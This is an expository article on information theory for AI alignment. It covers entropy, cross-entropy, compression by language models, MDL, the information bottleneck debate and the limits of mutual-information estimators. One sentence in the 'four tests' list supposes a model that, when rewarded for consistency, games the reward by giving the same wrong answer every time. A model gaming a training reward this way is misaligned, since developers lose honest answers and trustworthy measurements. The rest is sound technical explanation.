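# When Information Theory Can Answer Questions About AI Alignment

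## Entropy, mutual information and code length

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and how much one thing reveals about another. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, founded it in 1948 to work out how much traffic a telegraph or telephone line could carry. AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Alignment researchers use Shannon's quantities because many of their questions seem to be about information, such as whether a language model knows something it does not state, whether it is lying, whether its good behaviour will carry over to new situations, and how capable it is. A number in bits can sometimes settle such questions objectively, but people also apply correct numbers to the wrong question, and exact definitions are needed to tell the two cases apart.

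In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) acknowledged that messages often have meaning, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." He treated the actual message as one selected from a set of possible messages, each with some probability. Everything below has the same limit, because it depends on those probabilities and not on whether a message is true.

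### Entropy

Take a single outcome first. If something had probability p and then happened, its surprise is log(1/p), which is the same as −log p. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. An outcome of probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes x that a random variable X can take:

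H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because heads is barely surprising and tails, though surprising, is rare. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and with n possible outcomes it peaks at log n, when all are equally likely.

Shannon wanted a measure of uncertainty that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and comes out the same however a choice is split into steps. For example, choosing directly among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.46 bits. Splitting the choice into a fair coin toss (1 bit) followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits) gives the same average total. Shannon proved that only the entropy formula meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit,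 but saw the definition's real justification in what could be done with it.

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so a particular sentence has no entropy until someone specifies the alternatives and their probabilities. This matters in practice because a language model's answer has one entropy over possible wordings and another over possible meanings.

### Predicting with the wrong probabilities

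Usually nobody knows the true distribution p, and a model supplies its own estimate q. The average surprise of someone who relies on q while the world follows p is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

For the 90% coin, a forecaster who assumes it is fair pays 1 bit of surprise on every toss, against an entropy of 0.47. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the KL divergence, the price of believing q when p is true:

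KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It also depends on which distribution is the true one. A code designed for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time uses an average of 0.74 extra bits per flip if the coin is fair, while a code designed for a fair coin uses 0.53 extra bits if the coin lands heads 90% of the time. If a forecaster gives probability zero to an outcome that has a positive chance of happening, the divergence is infinite.

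In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Developers train it by minimizing cross-entropy, and they call the average cross-entropy per token the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as the loss. A loss of 3 bits per token, or 2.08 nats, gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens at each step. The loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's KL divergence from it. Nobody knows the true entropy of human writing, so we can't tell from the loss alone how much a model could still improve.

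### Why prediction and compression are the same task

An efficient code gives common symbols short codewords. Shannon pointed out that Morse code does this: E is a single dot, while Q, X and Z take longer sequences. If no codeword begins another, a reader can always tell where each one ends. Kraft's inequality states that in such a code the sum of 2^−ℓ over all codewords, where ℓ is a codeword's length in bits, is at most 1. A one-bit codeword contributes a half to this sum, and a three-bit codeword an eighth. Every such code therefore implies a probability distribution (perhaps with some probability left over), and every distribution Q implies a code with lengths of about −log Q(x), optimal to within one bit, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* An outcome of probability p thus takes −log p bits to record. Entropy is the shortest achievable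 average code length, and cross-entropy is the average length when the code is based on the wrong probabilities.

A code that comes within one bit of the entropy can still be wasteful if the sender codes each symbol separately. A toss of the 90% coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by coding a whole sequence at once. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates the method with the string AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the interval shrinks to 0.09 to 0.36. Its width, 0.27, is 0.45 × 0.6. After repeating this for the remaining letters, the coder sends a binary number that identifies the final interval, which takes seven digits for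 AIXI. A receiver with the same model can retrace every step to recover the string. The final width equals the probability that the model gave the whole string, so the message length is −log of that probability, plus a bit or two for the entire sequence.

For a text of n tokens the total comes to

Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

which is the model's cross-entropy on that text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, concludes that the success of such a compressor depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts. The equivalence also runs the other way. Delétang and colleagues turn gzip, the ordinary file compressor, into a predictor by checking how much longer the compressed file becomes with each candidate for the next symbol. A candidate that adds 3 bits gets a probability of 1/8 (after rescaling, if the probabilities do not sum to 1).

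Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters. With 26 letters and a space, that is roughly 2.4 bits per character instead of 4.75. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, or about 0.7 bits per character. The two results are only loosely comparable, since the Wikipedia file is full of predictable markup and the model had probably seen much of the text in training. The same model expanded random data to 103.2% of its original size, because under Kraft's inequality a code that shortens some strings has to lengthen others.

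### Paying for the model

The 8.9% excludes the size of the model. A receiver needs a copy of Llama 2 to decode the file, and at two bytes per parameter the model takes up about 14 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues include it, the compressed file is 1,408.9% of the original size. They also trained a model with 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the same file. It compresses the full file to 17.0% of the original size without its weights and 17.7% with them, so for one gigabyte of text the smaller model compresses far better than Llama 2 when the weights are counted.

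Counting both parts in this way gives a two-part code. For a hypothesis H and data D, the total length is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) = −log P(D | H) is the number that describe the data with its help. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is the advice to prefer the hypothesis that makes this sum smallest. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with curve fitting. A straight line through scattered points is cheap to describe but leaves large errors to record. For any n points there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through every one, which leaves no errors, but its coefficients are expensive, and it usually predicts new points from the same source badly. The shortest total tends to fall somewhere between, at a fairly simple curve with small errors.

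The main difficulty is choosing a code for the hypothesis, which determines L(H). Once the hypothesis assigns probabilities, there is only one sensible code for the data, but there are many for the hypothesis. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". The problem is worse for neural networks, because one has to decide how precisely to encode millions or billions of weights and which weights get short codes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) contains a proof that there are universal two-part codes, which do as well as any other up to an additive constant. The constant matters little for very large datasets, but for a modest one it may be bigger than the differences in code length that matter.

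A prequential code transmits the labels without a separate description of the hypothesis. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training recipe. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the untrained network's predictions, both sides train on that batch, the sender encodes the next batch using the updated network, and so on. The code length is the sum of −log Q(yᵢ | xᵢ), where Q is always the network trained on the earlier batches only. The receiver ends up with the trained model as well as the labels, even though the sender never transmits the weights. A network that learns quickly from few examples gives a short code. The drawback is the computation, since both parties must carry out the training.

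Kolmogorov complexity takes the same idea to its limit and allows any computer program as a description:

K(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts

Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. A source with 20% ones has an entropy of 0.72 bits per symbol, so this string compresses to about 72% of its length, or 7,200 bits. Unlike entropy, Kolmogorov complexity (K) is defined for a single string, without reference to other strings that could have occurred. A run of 10,000 ones and a patternless string of the same length have the same probability under a fair coin, and hence the same surprise,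 but very different complexity. K is more general than entropy in this way, but no program can compute it for every string, and its value depends, up to a constant, on the choice of programming language. Practical MDL uses narrower families of descriptions, in which it is possible to find the shortest one.

### Mutual information

Most alignment questions concern two things at once, such as a model's internal state and a fact about the world. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once Y is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

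I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives the example of a faulty disk drive that flips 10% of the bits it stores. Let X be a fair random bit and Y the bit that comes back. The uncertainty about X is 1 bit before Y is read. Afterwards, X equals Y with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so Y carries 0.53 bits of information about X. This matches the 0.53 in the coin example because mutual information is the average KL penalty for ignoring Y when predicting X.

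Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show whether X influences Y, Y influences X, or something else drives both. It also doesn't measure accuracy. A drive that flips 90% of its bits carries 0.53 bits, the same as one that flips 10%, and a drive that flips every bit carries a full bit, since a reader who knows about the fault can flip them back. By this measure, a witness who always gives the opposite of the true answer is as informative as an honest one.

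Processing a signal cannot add to its mutual information with the source. This is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, give a short proof. Someone who has Y and a function g(Y) knows as much about X as someone who has only Y, and discarding Y while keeping g(Y) can only increase uncertainty about X or leave it the same. On MacKay's disk drive, storing a bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate from 10% to about 3%. The three copies together carry 0.86 bits of information about the original, while the vote carries 0.82. Majority voting is the best way to guess the bit, but it loses information because the result doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous.

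Conditional mutual information measures what X reveals about Y to someone who already has Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Extra knowledge often reduces the information X adds about Y, but it can also increase it. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let Y be X₁ XOR X₂, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Given only X₁, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X₁; Y) = 0, and the same holds for X₂. Together, X₁ and X₂ determine Y, so they give 1 bit of information about it, and I(X₁; Y | X₂) = 1. Similarly, if Y records whether ten independent fair bits contain an odd number of ones, any nine of them give no information about Y.

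A researcher who scores a network's neurons one at a time can find that none of them carries any information about a property on its own, even though the layer as a whole determines it exactly. Adding up separate scores can also overstate the total. If X₂ and Y are both copies of X₁, and each input carries 1 bit about Y, the scores add up to 2 bits, but the pair carries only 1.

### Dependence, extraction and use

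The word "information" blurs three claims that need different evidence.

Mutual information measures statistical dependence as it would appear to an observer with unlimited computing power, so it can include dependence that real observers cannot detect. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If the seed has 128 bits and every seed gives a different string, the string carries all 128 bits of information about the seed. Yet under the cryptographic definition, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews, no efficient algorithm can tell a good generator's output from coin tosses, let alone recover the seed.

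The information a limited observer can extract is therefore a separate quantity (usable information is one attempt to define it), and it does not obey the same laws. Decrypting a file adds no mutual information beyond what the file and the key already held, but it makes the contents readable. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play using only the rules of a game and a learning algorithm. The rules and the algorithm both have short descriptions, so by classical measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. Finzi and colleagues think these measures miss something obvious, and they seem to be right.

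A network may not use information that an observer can extract from its activations. For example, the activations of a network that scores loan applications might encode the applicant's postcode so plainly that a simple program could read it, while the later layers give that signal zero weight. The postcode signal would then have no effect on the score, but measuring only the activations and the postcode would not reveal this. Someone has to change the signal and check whether the score changes.

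### Four tests

Anyone who offers one of these quantities as evidence about an AI system has four questions to answer.

1. Is the quantity well defined for this system? The mutual information between a training set and the weights a network learns from it can be infinite when the training algorithm is deterministic, as Yang and colleagues note.
2. Can anyone estimate it from the data available? Weights and internal features have so many dimensions that their mutual information with anything else is hard to estimate even where it is finite.
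3. Does a theorem or an experiment tie it to the question? Yang and colleagues cite a case in which the part of a network that encodes its inputs had memorized the training labels and still looked well compressed by the usual mutual-information criterion, so a good score there was no evidence of learning anything general.
4. Does the tie hold once developers train a model against the measure? If a model's answers vary more when they are wrong, a developer might reward consistency, and the model could then earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

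## Mutual information inside a trained network

A neural network turns its input X into an output through a series of layers, each a list of numbers calculated from the one before. The mutual information I(X; T) between the input and a hidden layer T looks like a natural measure of how much information about the input that layer retains. If I(X; T) fell during training, that would suggest the network was discarding details its task does not need, and perhaps that it would do well on inputs it had never seen.

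### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built a theory of deep learning on this idea. It starts from a trade-off that he and two colleagues described in 1999. If Y is the label that the network has to predict, a good representation holds little information about X and a lot about Y. The information bottleneck objective is to choose T so as to minimize

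I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

β sets the weight of a bit of information about the label relative to a bit about the input. When β is near zero, the best T discards everything about the input, and as β grows, the best T keeps more. For each amount of information T holds about X, there is a maximum amount it can hold about Y, and these maxima form a curve. Researchers plot each layer as a point on or below the curve and track how it moves during training.

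Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, calculated mutual information inside a very small network. Its input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 equally likely inputs, and its output was a yes-or-no label. The layers had between 2 and 12 neurons. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate the mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

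Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network 50 times from different random starting weights, and saw the same two phases each time. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. For the rest of the roughly 10,000 passes, they slowly lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. They believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the label, and they blamed it for most of the overfitting.

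### Why the true value is infinite or constant

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose first that X has finitely many possible values. Tanh maps different numbers to different results, so two inputs produce the same activations in a layer only if their weighted sums are equal in every neuron, which has probability zero for randomly chosen weights. T therefore identifies X, so H(X | T) = 0 and I(X; T) = H(X).

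For 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations is 12 bits in every layer, before, during and after training. Even a layer of two neurons can hold all 12 bits, because a real number has unlimited decimal places.

Suppose X is continuous, for example uniform between 0 and 1, and a neuron copies it. If the neuron's output is divided into four equal bins, knowing the bin gives 2 bits about X. With 1,024 bins it gives 10 bits, and each further halving of the bin width adds another bit. The network itself has no bins, so the true mutual information is infinite.

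Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that in deterministic networks with continuous inputs and common activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information is infinite for almost every choice of weights. With a finite dataset it is finite but piecewise constant, changing only when two inputs merge or separate. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot optimize it. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, can merge inputs and so keep the mutual information finite, but it is still piecewise constant.

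They also objected that mutual information ignores how a representation is arranged, which would be a problem even if its value were finite and known. One network might put all the "yes" inputs near 1 and all the "no" inputs near 0, while another scatters the two classes in alternating clumps. Both can have the same I(X; T) and I(T; Y), though a simple threshold separates the classes only in the first.

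### How the bin width draws the curve

If the true value cannot change, the rise and fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted must come from the bins. A single neuron can show how. Its activation is tanh(wX), where w is its weight and X is equally likely to be any of ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4. The true mutual information is 3 bits for any nonzero w. Weights usually grow during training, so the rows below can represent early, middle and late training.

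| Weight w | Activations for X = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bins of width 0.5 | Bins of width 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100, 0.197, 0.291, 0.380 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.245, 0.462, 0.635, 0.762 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 1 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.999 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

The negative inputs mirror the positive ones. With wide bins and a small weight, all four positive inputs land between 0 and 0.5, so the bin reveals only the sign of X. At the middle weight, they split evenly between two bins. At the largest weight, they all fall in the top bin because tanh flattens near 1. Across these three weights, the wide bins therefore produce a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, while the narrow bins produce a flat line. Narrow bins also fail to separate the inputs once the weight is large enough. At w = 2, three of the four positive inputs share the top bin, and the mutual information estimate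 drops to 1.8 bits.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues analysed a similar neuron with a Gaussian input in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper. They then returned to the full network and reproduced the two phases with the original code. When they used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Compression also disappeared from most layers when they kept the original number of bins but spaced them evenly over each neuron's input instead of its output.

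They also replaced tanh with ReLU, and information about the input then only increased in the ReLU layers. ReLU never flattens out on the positive side, so growing weights spread the activations over more bins. Larger networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, measured with a different estimator, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

Saxe and colleagues then tested the link between compression and generalization. Linear networks, which have no activation function, did not compress in their experiments, yet some generalized well and others overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and overfitted at the same time. Tanh networks also still compressed when each training step used the full dataset instead of a random batch, which removes the randomness from training. So none of the theory's main claims (a separate compression phase, its role in generalization,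 and its origin in random updates) holds in general.

Imagining noise on the activations avoids the need for bins, but the amount of noise is also an arbitrary choice. For a linear neuron wX with a Gaussian input of variance 1 and imagined noise of variance σ², the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²). With w = 1 and σ = 1, this is 0.5 bits. Multiplying w by ten and dividing the next layer's weight by ten leaves the network's function and generalization unchanged, but with the same noise it raises the mutual information to 3.3 bits.

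### Noise that belongs to the network

The problem goes away if the noise is part of how the network operates. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper has a section on the "crucial role" of noise, where they concede that without it mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. The mutual information is then finite, depends on the weights, and obeys the data processing inequality from layer to layer. (Binned values need not obey it, since later layers never receive the binned activations.) On handwritten digits, a network with a small amount of noise (standard deviation 0.05) made about 50 errors, the same as one without noise.

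In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, I(X; T) rose and then fell. Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall to clustering. Training pushes inputs with the same label towards the same activations, and once two inputs' activations are closer together than the noise, they become indistinguishable to the next layer. The mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that remain distinguishable. They also found that binned values in deterministic networks follow the same clustering, so the 2017 plots tracked clustering rather than a change in mutual information. A linear version of the network also compressed, so clustering doesn't require tanh.

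Their results don't support the idea that compression causes generalization. When they constrained the weights so that few neurons reached the flat ends of tanh, compression almost vanished, and accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

### A theorem in the theory's favour

Five years later, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, gave the theory something it had lacked, a proof that compression can limit the generalization gap, the difference between error on training data and error on new data. If the layers up to T were fixed before anyone drew the n training examples, then with high probability the gap is at most of the order of

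√[(I(X; T | Y) + 1) / n]

up to logarithmic factors. I(X; T | Y) is the part of the layer's information that a classifier can do without. When the same examples also train those layers, the bound needs a second term for the information that the layers hold about the training set. An earlier conjecture failed because it left this term out.

The theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs or a binned version of the layer. Kawaguchi and colleagues respond well to the objection that bins are arbitrary. Wider bins lower the information term, but the bound adds a penalty for how much the binning changes the network's loss. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training compresses anything. For a deterministic layer that keeps all inputs distinct, I(X; T | Y) equals H(X | Y) regardless of how the network was trained, so without bins this term cannot explain why one network generalizes better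 than another.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 image classifiers and estimated the information by adding noise only during measurement. The lowest value of I(X; T | Y) across the layers had a correlation of 0.71 with the generalization gap in loss, and including the training-set term raised the correlation to 0.85. However, averaging I(X; T | Y) over the layers instead of taking the minimum gave a correlation of only 0.21.

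*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) objects that the bound depends on the entropy H(T | Y), not on mutual information. This looks right for noisy networks. The full formula adds a term for the randomness of the layer, H(T | X, Y), to the mutual information term, and the two sum to H(T | Y). Noise that lowers the mutual information term raises the other, so adding noise to a layer need not improve the guarantee. In a deterministic layer the added term is zero, so the mutual information term equals H(T | Y).

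### Language models

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives a discrete prompt, so its activations hold a finite amount of information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer almost surely loses none of the information in its prompt. Given smooth activation functions, random starting weights and ordinary gradient descent, any two different prompts produce different final states at the last token with probability one. The researchers ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's states at every position.

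I(prompt; T) therefore equals H(prompt) at every stage of training, so by this measure language models never compress their prompts. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and coarse rounding can give different prompts the same T.) Residual connections also work against compression in a looser sense. They carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, which tends to preserve information (*What do your logits know?*, 2026).

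*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports Tishby's two phases in language models, using a much coarser measurement. The method keeps only the direction of each activation vector and represents it as a set of weights on 100 random reference directions, with closer ones weighted more. It then estimates how much information these weights carry about the current token, or the last few tokens, and about the tokens that follow. In OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both quantities first rose. Information about the current token then fell, while information about the next one held up. The 1-billion-parameter model showed only the first phase.

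This is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, because the fine detail of a state can identify the whole prompt while its general direction depends less and less on the exact current word. Conklin and colleagues use their estimate only to compare models on the same 10,000 samples of web text, and do not claim that it measures the true entropy of the activations.

They describe the models as close to "optimal" compression, which in practice means that the ratio of output information to input information is near 1, a looser standard than the true bottleneck curve. The ratio can in principle exceed 1 here, because a state depends on earlier words that the short labels leave out, so the state can hold more information about the next token than about the current one.

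Even so, across 47 open models the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, though it did not predict how well models follow instructions. Conklin and colleagues also estimated how much the activations reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. This measure bears more directly on alignment, and its correlation with performance was higher, at 0.76. But it does not measure how aligned a model is. The preferred responses were often simply more correct or more relevant, as they note, so a capable model would distinguish them from the rejected ones whatever its aims. They have not yet tested whether either measure works for choosing or training models.

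### What is left of the theory

Part of Tishby's intuition holds in a narrower form. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 relevant to the task and 70 irrelevant. Assuming Gaussian noise of fixed size, they found that the hidden layer's total information about the input did not fall. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones grew. Networks can therefore learn to suppress irrelevant information as they fit the task, but measuring only the total information can miss this.

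Clustering also occurs, and mutual information measures it properly when the noise is part of the network. In a deterministic network, a binned or blurred estimate can still help compare models or stages of training if the resolution stays fixed and other reasonable resolutions would give the same result. The 2017 curves do not meet the second condition.

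## Estimating mutual information from samples

In many cases mutual information is finite and meaningful, such as when it measures how much a model's answer reveals about a secret in its prompt. Calculating it requires the probability of every pair (x, y), but a researcher usually has only N sampled pairs. How much the researcher can infer from those pairs depends on what else they know.

### The ln N limit

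*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on methods that use N sampled pairs to compute a lower bound on mutual information. It covers any method whose result, for every distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. When N is at least 50, such a method returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, regardless of its algorithm or computing power.

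A related proof gives a simpler limit, ln N. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the distribution of real pairs, p, to the distribution of shuffled pairs, q, in which each x gets a random y. Suppose a method knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. Now mix a little of p into q:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

With probability at least 1/4, N draws from q̃ include none from the p part and so look exactly like draws from q. But q̃ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it, so KL(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. A method that is safe for every distribution must therefore give an estimate of at most ln N on q̃. Since samples from q̃ often look like samples from q, its estimate on q must also be at most ln N, except with small probability.

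In this setting, certifying 20 nats (29 bits) takes at least e^20, or about 485 million, samples. The general theorem gives a much lower minimum of about 1,800 samples, which may not be enough. For larger values, even this looser limit is prohibitive. McAllester and Stratos estimate that two related news articles share about 120 bits, and under the general theorem, certifying that much would take at least 10^17 samples.

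The general theorem relies on repeated samples. If 1,000 samples are all different, the source might have infinitely many possible values, but a source with 10 million equally likely values would also produce no repeats about 95% of the time. The entropy of that second source is only 16 nats, and its mutual information with another variable cannot exceed its entropy.

The theorem limits only what an estimator can guarantee. An estimate of 100 nats can still be correct, but only the estimator's assumptions about the distribution can justify trusting that estimate.

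### How the main estimators work

The plug-in estimate replaces each probability with an observed frequency, and it tends to be too high. Suppose someone tosses two unrelated fair coins twice. A quarter of the time, both coins change between tosses, so the counts show a perfect correlation and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, though the true value is 0. For variables with a fixed number of values, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and researchers can subtract most of it. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) applies one such correction to pairs of tokens in ordinary text, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses another. Counting is useless for whole documents. If no text appears twice in 10,000 pairs, the plug-in estimate is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, whether or not the texts in each pair are related.

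*Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, gives the standard method for continuous data. For each of the N sampled pairs, the method finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, then counts how many points lie within that distance on X alone (n_x) and on Y alone (n_y). The estimate is roughly the average of ln[kN / (n_x n_y)], which is near zero for unrelated variables and rises with dependence. The method works well if the density of points is nearly uniform within each neighbourhood. This assumption fails with many dimensions, because even the nearest neighbour is far away.

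Neural estimators train a network T, called a critic, to give real pairs higher scores than shuffled ones. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) trains the critic to maximize

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

With exact averages, this expression never exceeds the mutual information, and the best critic reaches it. Averages over samples can be far less accurate. Song and Ermon proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) that even for a perfect critic, the average of e^T over n shuffled pairs has variance at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats. With 10 nats and 128 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 13, while the true value of the average is 1. Rare pairs with very high scores dominate the exact average, and most samples contain none of them. The 2018 paper that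 introduced MINE includes a theorem stating that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

InfoNCE avoids this instability by comparing x's true partner with K − 1 other values of Y. The critic scores all K candidates, and the estimate is the average of ln(K × the true partner's share of the total score). That share cannot exceed 1, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With 16 candidates, the estimate is at most 2.77 nats, or 4 bits, even if Y contains a full copy of a 64-bit secret.

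The difference-of-entropies estimator uses the identity I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Researchers train one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtract the second model's cross-entropy loss from the first's. Each loss is at least as high as the entropy it estimates, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

McAllester and Stratos compared these methods on correlated Gaussian variables with 128 dimensions, using 128 fresh samples in each of 3,000 training steps. They tuned every method using the true mutual information, so the results (in nats) are a best case.

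| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE estimates go no higher than ln 128, or about 4.85 nats. The difference of entropies gives excellent estimates here, with models that suited the data. When Song and Ermon tried a similar approach, it was the best method on Gaussian data but did poorly after they cubed one variable. Cubing is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. On real text, McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits for related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. Their estimate for randomly shuffled pairs was about −2.5 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so errors of a few bits are possible even in this easy case.

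### Tests with known answers

Song and Ermon also devised three checks that don't require knowing the true mutual information. The estimate should be zero for independent variables. It should not change when a processed copy of the data is added, because of the data processing inequality. It should double when a problem is combined with an independent copy of itself. On images of handwritten digits and small photographs, no estimator passed all three checks. Critic-based methods failed the doubling test, and their estimates barely rose when they were already large. The method that modelled the distributions directly passed that test but failed the other two. Song and Ermon concluded that mutual information may have little to do with the success of networks trained to maximize such estimates.

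Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, object that such checks can mislead because nobody knows the true mutual information. They construct pairs for which it is known. Two different pictures of the same digit, either 0 or 1, share exactly 1 bit, and tiling several such pictures adds more. They construct similar pairs from numerical representations (embeddings) of film reviews. When the true value was 10 bits, the mean squared error on the reviews was 17.8 for InfoNCE, 2.0 for MINE and 0.3 for the best version of SMILE. SMILE is Song and Ermon's own estimator, which clips extreme scores.

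This result is more encouraging, but Lee and Rhee had fine-tuned the embeddings so that the shared label was easy to read. When they instead took the pictures' representations from successive layers of an image classifier, the estimates were lower in the early layers than in the later ones. By the data processing inequality, later layers can't contain more information than earlier ones, so the early estimates must have missed some. A researcher comparing layers could easily mistake that error for a real difference between them.

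*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) tests estimators on 40 tasks where the true mutual information is known, many of them made by applying reversible transformations to Gaussian variables. In a further test with 10,000 samples, neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats on Gaussian data, but only up to about 2 nats after a spiral transformation that leaves the mutual information unchanged. When only two pairs of coordinates were related and the rest were noise, the nearest-neighbour method found about 70% of the information with 5 dimensions on each side and 10% with 25. Neural estimators were more accurate on these tasks. All the methods did poorly on long-tailed Student distributions, and Czyż and colleagues suspect this is because the information comes from regions that are rarely sampled.

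Newer estimators have not removed these problems. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) found "no universal winner" among nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion methods. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. The diffusion estimator compares the model's denoised versions of X with and without Y as an input, and adds up the squared differences over all noise levels. It has no ln K ceiling, and on 64-dimensional Gaussian data it recovered about 100 of 128 nats. After a transformation that only made each coordinate uniform, it recovered about 50 nats.

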